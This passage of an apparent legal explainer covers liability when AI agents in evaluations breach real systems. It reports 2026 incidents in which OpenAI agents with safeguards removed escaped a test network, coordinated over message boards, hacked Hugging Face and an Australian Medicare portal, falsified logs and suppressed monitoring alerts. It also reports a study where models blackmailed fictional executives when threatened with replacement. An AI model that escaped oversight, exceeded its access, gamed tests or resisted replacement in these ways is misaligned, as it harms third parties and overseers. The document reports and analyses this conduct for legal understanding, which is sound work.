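# Legal and financial risks when an AI model breaks the law during testing

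## What it means for a model to break the law in a test

An AI model "breaks the law in a test" when, during an evaluation, it does something that would be a crime if a person did it to a real victim. Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do, before or after its release. AI labs run them on hacking, fraud and trading. Many of the models they now test are agents, which take a series of actions through software tools with little human direction. Some evaluations involve only simulated computers and markets, but in 2026 several reached real companies and government systems, and lawsuits followed.

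Saying that a model broke the law is imprecise, because a model cannot be guilty of anything. A court can only decide whether a person or company committed an offence through the model, owes money for what the model did, or broke a rule that a regulator enforces. The answer depends on whose computer the model accessed, who had agreed to the access, and what the people running the test knew.

### Why labs test for criminal skills

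A lab that sells an agent able to write and run code needs to know whether a customer could use it to break into a bank. The most direct way to find out is to have the agent attempt a break-in during a test. Labs can do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark, ExploitGym, tests how well agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Similarly, a firm that lets an agent write to investors or place orders on an exchange will want to know beforehand whether the agent would lie or rig a price for profit.

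A model that behaves well in an obviously fake test may behave worse outside it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes an experiment in which a developer put 16 advanced models to work in a fictitious company, with access to e-mail and sensitive information. The company then told the models that it would replace them, or changed its objectives so that they conflicted with the models' assigned goals. In some cases the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to fictional competitors, even despite express instructions not to. Some behaved worse when the testers told them that the environment was real than when told it was a test. Everything in the experiment was fictional, so a lab can get at least some of the benefit of realism without connecting the model to anything real.

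The usual ways of making a test more realistic also give the model more ways to reach outside systems. The test environment, meaning the computers and network in which the lab tests the model, should have no connection to those systems. But realistic work requires software packages, online tools, passwords and sometimes the internet. A lab that wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability may also weaken the safeguards that would make it refuse. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI said the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, primarily involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

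Hacking tests pose a further difficulty because they measure skill at getting through barriers, and the test environment is itself a barrier. Developers also have to account for reward hacking, where a system reaches its goal in a way nobody intended. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agent had looked for the benchmark's reference solutions on their platform instead of solving the assigned problem.

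### Four situations

A simulated offence is conduct that would be a crime on a live system (a real computer, account or market that people outside the test use) but that affects only an imitation of one. Examples include blackmailing fictional executives and stealing invented customer records from a dummy server on the lab's own network. In the server example, ordinarily nobody commits a hacking offence, because the lab owns every machine and has given the agent access. This is so even if the agent's output shows that it mistakes the server for a real one, because, according to the Law Commission, the relevant person's knowledge matters, not the system's.

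An act against a live system is usually lawful if the system's owner has agreed to it. Suppose a bank signs a contract allowing a lab's agent to attack its website over one weekend. The intrusion is real, but the bank has authorised it. Authorisation is permission, from someone entitled to give it, that makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful. In the United Kingdom, the basic hacking offence in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers only unauthorised access. If the agent moves on to the computers of the bank's payroll supplier, the contract does not authorise that access, because the supplier did not sign it.

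That last step would be an unplanned act on the live system of a third party, meaning a person or organisation that is outside the test and has not agreed to it. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-known example. In such cases the model has done the kind of thing that hacking laws forbid, but whether anyone committed an offence depends on what the people behind the test intended and expected. If they neither wanted nor expected the intrusion, a hacking charge will usually fail. The lab may still owe compensation or face action by a regulator.

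A lab is in a much worse position if it ordered the act on a live system, or foresaw it and tolerated it. Ordering an attack on a stranger's computer can plainly be an offence. Tolerating one can be too, if the offence can be committed without intention. For example, a lab's logs might show that agents in three runs escaped through the same faulty server and entered strangers' computers, and a manager might start a fourth run unchanged because the results are valuable. A public-interest law nonprofit made a similar accusation when it sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The nonprofit would have to prove that OpenAI actually knew this.

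### The act and the state of mind

Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind (mens rea). The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) describes this rule for the United States. In Australia, *3.1 Elements*, in the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal Criminal Code, uses the terms physical elements and fault elements. In an evaluation, the physical events are often easier to establish because computers keep logs. The state of mind is more open to dispute because it has to belong to a human being.

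Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court listed four, from most to least: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. "Purpose" is roughly what English and Australian lawyers call intention. The table below applies definitions from the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), which also covers strict liability, to one hypothetical case. In that case, an engineer at a lab starts a hacking evaluation, and the agent gets out through a network filter and breaks into a hospital's server.

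| State of mind | Meaning | The engineer and the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A conscious aim to bring about the result | She gives the agent the hospital's address because she wants it to break in |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | She wants only a test score, but every earlier run went through the same hole into the same hospital, and she has left the hole open |
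| Recklessness | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and going ahead anyway | A colleague warns her that the filter often fails, and she starts the run to meet a deadline |
| Negligence | No awareness of a danger that a reasonable person would have seen | She never thinks to check the filter, and a careful engineer would have |
| Strict liability | State of mind is irrelevant | She checked the filter properly and it failed for a reason nobody could have found |

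In the bottom row, the engineer is liable only if the particular law does not require fault. American criminal law drops that requirement for a limited group of offences, generally involving dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances. Australia has two types of no-fault liability. A reasonable mistake of fact is a defence under strict liability, as the Attorney-General's Department explains, but not under absolute liability.

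One offence can require different states of mind for its different parts. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person must intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at a particular computer, so the engineer in the top row could not avoid liability by saying that the choice of hospital did not matter. But the engineer who ignored her colleague's warning was aware only of a risk, which is not enough under section 1. Under section 3 of the same Act, on impairing computers, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that the act was unauthorised. Recklessness applies more widely in Australia, where it is the default for circumstances and results if an offence names no fault element, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *5.6 Offences that do not specify fault elements*.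 United States federal law has no uniform definitions of these terms, so each statute must be read separately.

Experts do not always use these words the same way either. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed, because the company would have to be "at least reckless". He explained this as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. In the table's ranking, that standard is nearly knowledge, which is much harder to prove than awareness of a serious risk.

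Each incident affects what a lab can later claim not to have known. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, says that only the first organisation whose agents carried out such a hack could say it had not known they were capable of it. He would call a repetition "knowing". That seems too strong, because a lab may know that agents sometimes escape without being practically certain that they will do so in a particular run. Past incidents do make it much harder for a lab to deny that it was aware of a risk, which is one element of recklessness. Recklessness also requires that taking the risk was unjustifiable, which depends partly on the lab's precautions. In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti,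 compared the lab's position to owning a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked, though he did not say that the models were such tigers.

The Law Commission gives a financial example of the same gap. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false statements win more agreements. Under English law, it is an offence to induce such agreements by making statements that one knows are false or is reckless about. But no employee read the messages, so it may be equally hard to show that the company knew a statement was false or that it saw the risk and took it unreasonably. If the prosecution proves neither, nobody has committed the offence, even though investors signed because of false statements.

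### Prosecution, lawsuits and regulators

In a criminal case the state usually brings the charge and must prove every element, including the defendant's state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison for individuals, and to fines, forfeiture of assets and orders to repay victims. Prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. ABC News reported that, as of September 2026, the FBI had announced no investigation of the AI intrusions, and that its director, Kash Patel, had suggested it would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Patel's approach would cover only the top row of the table, while Blanche's could cover any state of mind that the statute accepts.

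A civil suit normally comes from someone who claims to have suffered harm, although some laws let other groups sue. The claimant only has to show that the case is more likely than not to be true (the balance of probabilities), and for many claims does not have to prove a guilty mind. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A successful claimant receives damages or an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop). The nonprofit that sued in September 2026 argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Hugging Face itself had chosen not to take legal action at the time of AFP's report in August, but a victim's decision not to sue does not bind prosecutors or regulators, and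 in this case it did not prevent the nonprofit from suing.

In a regulatory action, a public authority must show a breach of the rules it enforces, but often does not have to prove intent. It can impose or seek penalties and changes in practice. Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson thought that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could treat an agent's hack as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that European Union regulators can fine companies under the AI Act for failing to disclose certain AI interactions.

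Public authorities also bring civil cases. California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to IBTimes UK. He asked for an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation proven at trial. The allegations are unproven, and none of the claims is a criminal charge.

### Who can answer for the model

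The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia do not treat an AI model as a person who can be prosecuted. The Law Commission says that AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, started from the same premise in its July 2026 statement on civil liability for AI harms. The European Parliament raised the idea of a new legal status for robots in 2017, but the idea had gone no further by 2025. In the United States, the law professor Matthew Tokson told AFP that courts had never had to deal with nonhuman intent, and that he did not expect them to accept it yet.

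Legislators could give AI models legal personality, as they have done for companies. The Law Commission says this would ensure that somebody was always liable, but developers might use a model with no money to shield themselves from liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) rejects the idea for criminal law because it is difficult to give agents traceable identities and to assign intent to them. It proposes holding developers strictly liable for systemic risks instead.

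For now, the legal question is always which people or companies are responsible. Johnson reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the summer's events would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution matters because companies answer for many of their employees' crimes, but an agent is not an employee. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that the American and English rules on corporate crime both depend on finding a human being with a guilty mind.

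Axios observes that in ordinary commercial use, responsibility may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. A lab testing its own model is maker, deployer and user at once, so it is the obvious first party to hold responsible, with few others to share the blame.

Individual staff can also be defendants, such as the engineer who started the run or the manager who approved it. After a self-driving Uber test car was involved in a death in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the human safety driver. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the case as a warning that blame may fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had.

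An external evaluator (an outside firm, institute or government body that tests a lab's model) may contribute more directly to the harm than the lab does, for instance if the evaluator's staff built the test network and left it open. The Law Commission lists testing as a separate step in the AI supply chain that a different entity may carry out, and finds that each participant's duties are currently unclear.

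Cloud and tool providers supply the machines and software the agent uses, often without knowing about the test. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that companies hosting models may deserve a share of liability when their own choices contribute to the harm. If the agent broke into a provider's systems while escaping the test environment, that provider would more likely be a plaintiff than a defendant.

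## How tests reached real systems in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of an evaluation reaching live systems. There are three main accounts of it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and the third works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The third account is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November.

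These accounts deserve different weight. A claimant could use what OpenAI concedes in its own report as an admission against it, although outside lawyers advised the company throughout its response. The three researchers took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and had access to more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and the researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. California's complaint consists of allegations that no court has tested.

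### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym hacking benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it offers to customers, and on a research model that only a few of its staff used. In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to attack it. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target.

To find the models' upper limit, OpenAI switched off the classifiers (filters) that stop its products from carrying out dangerous cyber tasks. It also left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial coding agent to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI relied on network barriers instead. It later found that its product settings could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the benchmark, and that the second model would have flagged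 most of the dangerous actions. The filters would have blocked the test itself, but the instructions and the second model might not have, so a claimant could reasonably ask why OpenAI left those two out.

Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. The benchmark's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group.

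The problems began on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run needed online files that it could not reach and tried to break through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another on that server, a use OpenAI had not intended. One agent that had internet access used a Hugging Face user's login token that it had found exposed online. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

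On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. However, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The server failed late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered the takeover and took the server offline. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

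The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, each meant to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents collected Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of others. They downloaded four private code repositories, took production credentials and rows from private datasets, and posted some of the private data in public datasets. One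 agent altered a private source repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the activity had no impact on customer data, but it was referring to its own customers. The agents also stored stolen credentials in a customer's account on another company's file-storage platform and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.

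Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On a personal website, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report, which begin on 9 July, and gets 17,613 actions. The agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, so the total includes earlier actions on other machines and is not a count of intrusions.

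Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside the company's own systems. Its staff linked this activity to the attack the next day, a week after the attack had ended, when credentials they had recovered matched ones stolen from Hugging Face.

### Where the accounts of the attack differ

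OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the intended attacks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject flags obtained that way. This explanation is more detailed and rests on the agents' recorded reasoning, although the researchers had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

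The exact motive makes little legal difference, since no human asked for the attack in either version. A claimant could make more use of the finding that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A court would not treat that recognition as OpenAI's own knowledge, but a monitor could have read the agents' reasoning. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

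The logs are imperfect evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had falsified some record of what they did, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

It is also unclear whether to call the activity evaluation or training. OpenAI and the outside researchers both say the July attack happened during an evaluation, but several of the May warnings came from training runs. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removes protections while "experimenting with and training its models". OpenAI says it removed them because it needed to measure what a model could really do, which suits an evaluation much better than a training run.

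Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In its review after the attack, OpenAI found that its training process had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of a task. During one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds. These findings help explain the attack, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, because it made them afterwards.

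In July OpenAI called the research model "pre-release", as Axios reported, but in August it wrote that the model had not been intended for release. The later description makes it harder to defend the test as a step towards a safer product, although OpenAI also tests the models that only its own staff use.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found three runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest case dated from April, according to Fortune (2026). The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that the incidents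 involved production data, malware that a model had uploaded publicly and a compromised company network.

In all three cases, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise (a contest in which the player hacks into a computer to find a hidden flag). Irregular, an external evaluator, provided the test environment. Defense One (2026) reported that the prompts told the models they would have no real internet access, so they treated every system they could reach as part of the exercise. The environment was actually online, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

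The prompts told the model that it was offline. They would help Anthropic defend itself against a charge of intentional hacking, because people who tell a model this presumably believe it. The prompts would help much less against a claim of negligence, because testing the network connection should have exposed the mistake.

Accounts differ on whether any of the victims noticed the intrusions. GovTech reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations detected them at the time. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed, which implies that the third had. Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest intrusion.

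Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026 (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). During another capture-the-flag exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. The first review's count of three was therefore a minimum, even for runs Anthropic had already completed.

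Meta's case also involved Irregular. In August Meta confirmed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed the company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company, and it denies that the model escaped from a test environment. Google has also acknowledged unauthorised access to real systems, which it traced to a misconfigured environment connected to the internet.

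Anthropic and Meta describe Irregular's part differently. Anthropic refers to a "misunderstanding," which implies shared fault, while Meta refers to a "misconfiguration by Irregular," which places the fault on the evaluator. Both labs have an interest in how others divide the blame, and a court would want to see the contracts and the messages in which the parties agreed on the test setup.

### Government systems and other websites

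OpenAI kept finding affected organisations after the summer, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100, according to Tom's Guide. The activity behind these notices varied greatly in seriousness. Some agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, while others had edited public wiki pages to leave messages for one another. Reuters found ten more websites where the agents had communicated, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. As ITPro explains, the agents had not hacked these sites, and their messages were closer to spam.

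The Australian case was more serious. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. Australia began a forensic investigation. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* identifies the target as a government health website and reports that the agent bypassed its restrictions while looking for government data. It also reports that agents reached US government sites, and repeats an allegation that they leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the Hugging Face attack the most severe event the company has seen.

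The California Attorney General alleges further attacks on foreign government databases containing health information, and on databases of code "that powers countless applications". The allegation about code databases is separate from an episode in OpenAI's own report. On 13 July, agents used a RubyGem, a package of code in the Ruby programming language, to attack OpenAI's internal package server. That episode is not evidence of an attack on the public RubyGems library, from which programmers download such packages.

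The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). That is about one run in twelve, compared with three in 141,006 in Anthropic's first review. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the institute counted unauthorised actions of any kind, while Anthropic counted break-ins to organisations' production systems.

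Two reports from October describe behaviour other than breaking into a third party's system. OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

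### The cases compared

The table below lists the cases in which an agent acted on live systems. A dash marks a detail missing from the reports described above.

| Case | What the model was told | What humans had chosen | Who was affected | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Attack a target program and retrieve a flag | To switch off product safeguards, and to resume testing two days after discovering the server takeover | Hugging Face, including five customer datasets, and customers of two other services | Hugging Face |
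| Anthropic, first three cases, from April | Capture a flag, with no real internet access | To use Irregular's environment, which was online because of a misunderstanding | Three organisations | Anthropic, in its July review, unless one victim had noticed earlier |
| Anthropic, fourth case, January | Capture a flag | A test setup that turned out to have internet access | – | Anthropic, in August |
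| Meta, disclosed in August | Complete a cybersecurity test | To use Irregular, which left the model online by mistake | One unnamed company | – |
| Google | – | A misconfigured environment with internet access | Owners of real systems | – |
| OpenAI and the Australian government | Apparently, to find government data | – | A government health website and an internal server | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | – | Parties on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs | The institute |

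### The facts a lawyer would pick out

Nobody disputes that OpenAI removed safeguards on purpose, but the California Attorney General and OpenAI disagree about whether the remaining protection was good enough. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable". OpenAI describes the environment as secure and points out that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. That is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen this particular route, but a weaker one to the claim that it should have foreseen an escape. Agents had already reached the internet through the same server in May and taken control of it in June.

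OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of those early signals could have triggered an earlier response. California goes further, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs because its internal culture put growth ahead of safety. The difference between ignoring and missing a sign matters because only a person who sees a risk can be reckless about it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board in early July. But one team had seen agents passing notes in May, and the on-call staff knew about it in June when they let the evaluation continue. A claimant would want to know what those employees reported and to whom.

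Besides the incidents, labs now have measurements of how often models try to escape their test environments. According to Business Today, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's test runs, and a Mythos model reportedly did so in 25 per cent. Some of these tests were designed to provoke such behaviour, so the rates do not predict how often a model will escape in ordinary use. But a lab that has recorded these attempts would find it hard to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

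The network errors in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases suggest negligence, because nothing in the labs' accounts indicates that anyone wanted the models to be online or knew that they were.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. NPR also reports that the higher figure exceeds both OpenAI's disclosures and outside researchers' findings. Only California's description of the admission is public. In the statements quoted by NPR and the Associated Press, OpenAI did not address the number and objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

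A loss-of-control incident is any case in which an agent acted outside the limits its operator had set, such as a break-in confined to OpenAI's own servers or a message left on a public wiki. Even if the figure of 80 incidents is right, it would not necessarily mean that OpenAI's agents hacked 80 victims. The attorney general's office blurs this distinction when it calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", a phrase quoted by The Vanguard USA. The figure is also not comparable with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified, since one incident can affect several organisations. The dates of the undisclosed incidents may matter more than their number. Any that OpenAI knew about before 7 July 2026 would help show what risk it was taking when it restarted its evaluations, and later ones would help show whether it had fixed the problem.

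## Whether an intrusion by a model meets the definition of hacking

The main hacking offences in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and California require that a person intended the unauthorised access or at least knew about it, so proof that a lab knew it was taking a risk is not enough by itself to make an intrusion a crime. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by a London law firm, concludes that the agents' actions would probably breach American hacking law if a human had performed them. The requirement of intent or knowledge is hard to meet here because no human performed the actions and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted them.

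### What the CFAA requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, is section 1030 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Most of its offences concern a "protected computer". The term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce or communication. In practice, this covers almost every computer on the internet.

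A person commits the basic offence, in section 1030(a)(2), by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. Exceeding authorised access means using permitted access to get or change information one has no right to get or change, as when someone logs in to a shared service with their own account and opens another customer's files. The offence does not require damage.

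The three offences in section 1030(a)(5) require damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Copying a file leaves the original intact and available, so stealing data is not obviously damage. Altering a private source repository, as one agent did at Hugging Face, is much more clearly damage.

A person violates (a)(5)(A) by knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The offence does not require access, so it can cover someone who knocks a website offline from outside. An engineer who starts an agent may well be knowingly transmitting commands, but she commits the offence only if she also intends the damage.

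A person violates (a)(5)(B) by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causing damage. Under (a)(5)(C), the access must also be intentional and unauthorised, but no particular state of mind about the damage is required. The prosecution must instead prove loss as well as damage. Loss includes a victim's reasonable costs of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring its systems, so it covers what a company pays investigators after a break-in.

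Section 1030(b) punishes attempts and conspiracies. Under general American criminal law, an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, while a conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. A lab that directs an agent to break into a stranger's server could therefore be charged even if the firewall blocks the agent. A prosecutor could not use these rules against a lab whose model escaped by accident, because the lab neither intended the crime nor agreed to it. The messages that hundreds of agents exchanged before attacking Hugging Face do not amount to a conspiracy either, because the parties to a conspiracy must be legal persons.

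### How far the recklessness argument goes

Three lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr suggest that prosecutors could use the word "recklessly" in (a)(5)(B) to bring a case without proving that anyone wanted the break-in (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). They argue that a lab could be reckless if it gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting vulnerabilities, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and left it some connection to the internet.

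Recklessness can be enough for the damage, but the lab must have intended the access. If a lab tells an agent to enter a stranger's server and look around without changing anything, and the agent deletes a database, the lab intended the access and its recklessness about the deletion would complete the offence. If an agent escapes and enters a server that nobody wanted it to enter, the charge fails because the access was not intended, and a court would not need to consider the damage.

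Recklessness cannot substitute for intentional access, which both (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) require. If disabling the safeguards could count as intentional access, a prosecutor would hardly need to prove recklessness, because (a)(5)(C) requires only damage and loss after the access. Recklessness mainly affects the sentence. A first offence under (a)(5)(C) carries up to one year in prison. Under (a)(5)(B), the maximum is five years if the offence caused certain harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers within a year.

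The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite also involved deliberate access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers. He had designed it to enter other people's machines, although it did more damage than he planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's vehicle, and the court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent. *Morris* does help prosecutors in one respect, because it shows that a person can commit the offence through software that acts without further direction. An agent's autonomy would therefore not protect an engineer who wanted the break-in.

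Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. A court could hold that anyone who connects a hacking agent to the internet intends to access whatever the agent breaks into. That would considerably stretch the word "intentionally", and American courts resolve serious doubts about the scope of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

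The lawyers also cite Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order may make an investigation more likely, but only Congress can change the elements of the offence.

### Proving that someone knew

Federal prosecutors must also follow the Department of Justice's charging policy. Under the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the department's manual for prosecutors, last updated in May 2022, they may charge someone with access "without authorization" only if three conditions are met. First, nobody entitled to give permission had authorised the defendant to access the computer under any circumstances. Second, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Third, the prosecution would serve the department's goals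 of protecting privacy and cybersecurity.

The defendant must have known those facts at the time of the conduct. The policy lists several kinds of evidence that can prove this, including technical barriers meant to keep people out (even if they failed), messages telling the defendant to stay away, and the defendant's own statements or behaviour.

When an agent acts alone, such warnings may reach only the software. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in June 2026 when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal's blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way round them. If a person had seen those refusals and carried on, prosecutors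 would have had good evidence of awareness, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI saw them at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, almost two months later.

If a lab learns of an intrusion only after it has ended, that later knowledge cannot make the access intentional. But if an employee sees that an agent is still inside a stranger's system and decides to leave it running, that looks much more like intentional access, and the logs would record when the employee made the decision.

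The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind state prosecutors or private claimants, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. Some of its factors would favour charging a lab if the elements of the offence were met. Under the policy, prosecutors should consider whether the case involves a new area of criminal activity, a novel technique or a repeat offender, and whether the system affected public health. They should decline to prosecute good-faith security research.

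### Whether repeated incidents change the answer

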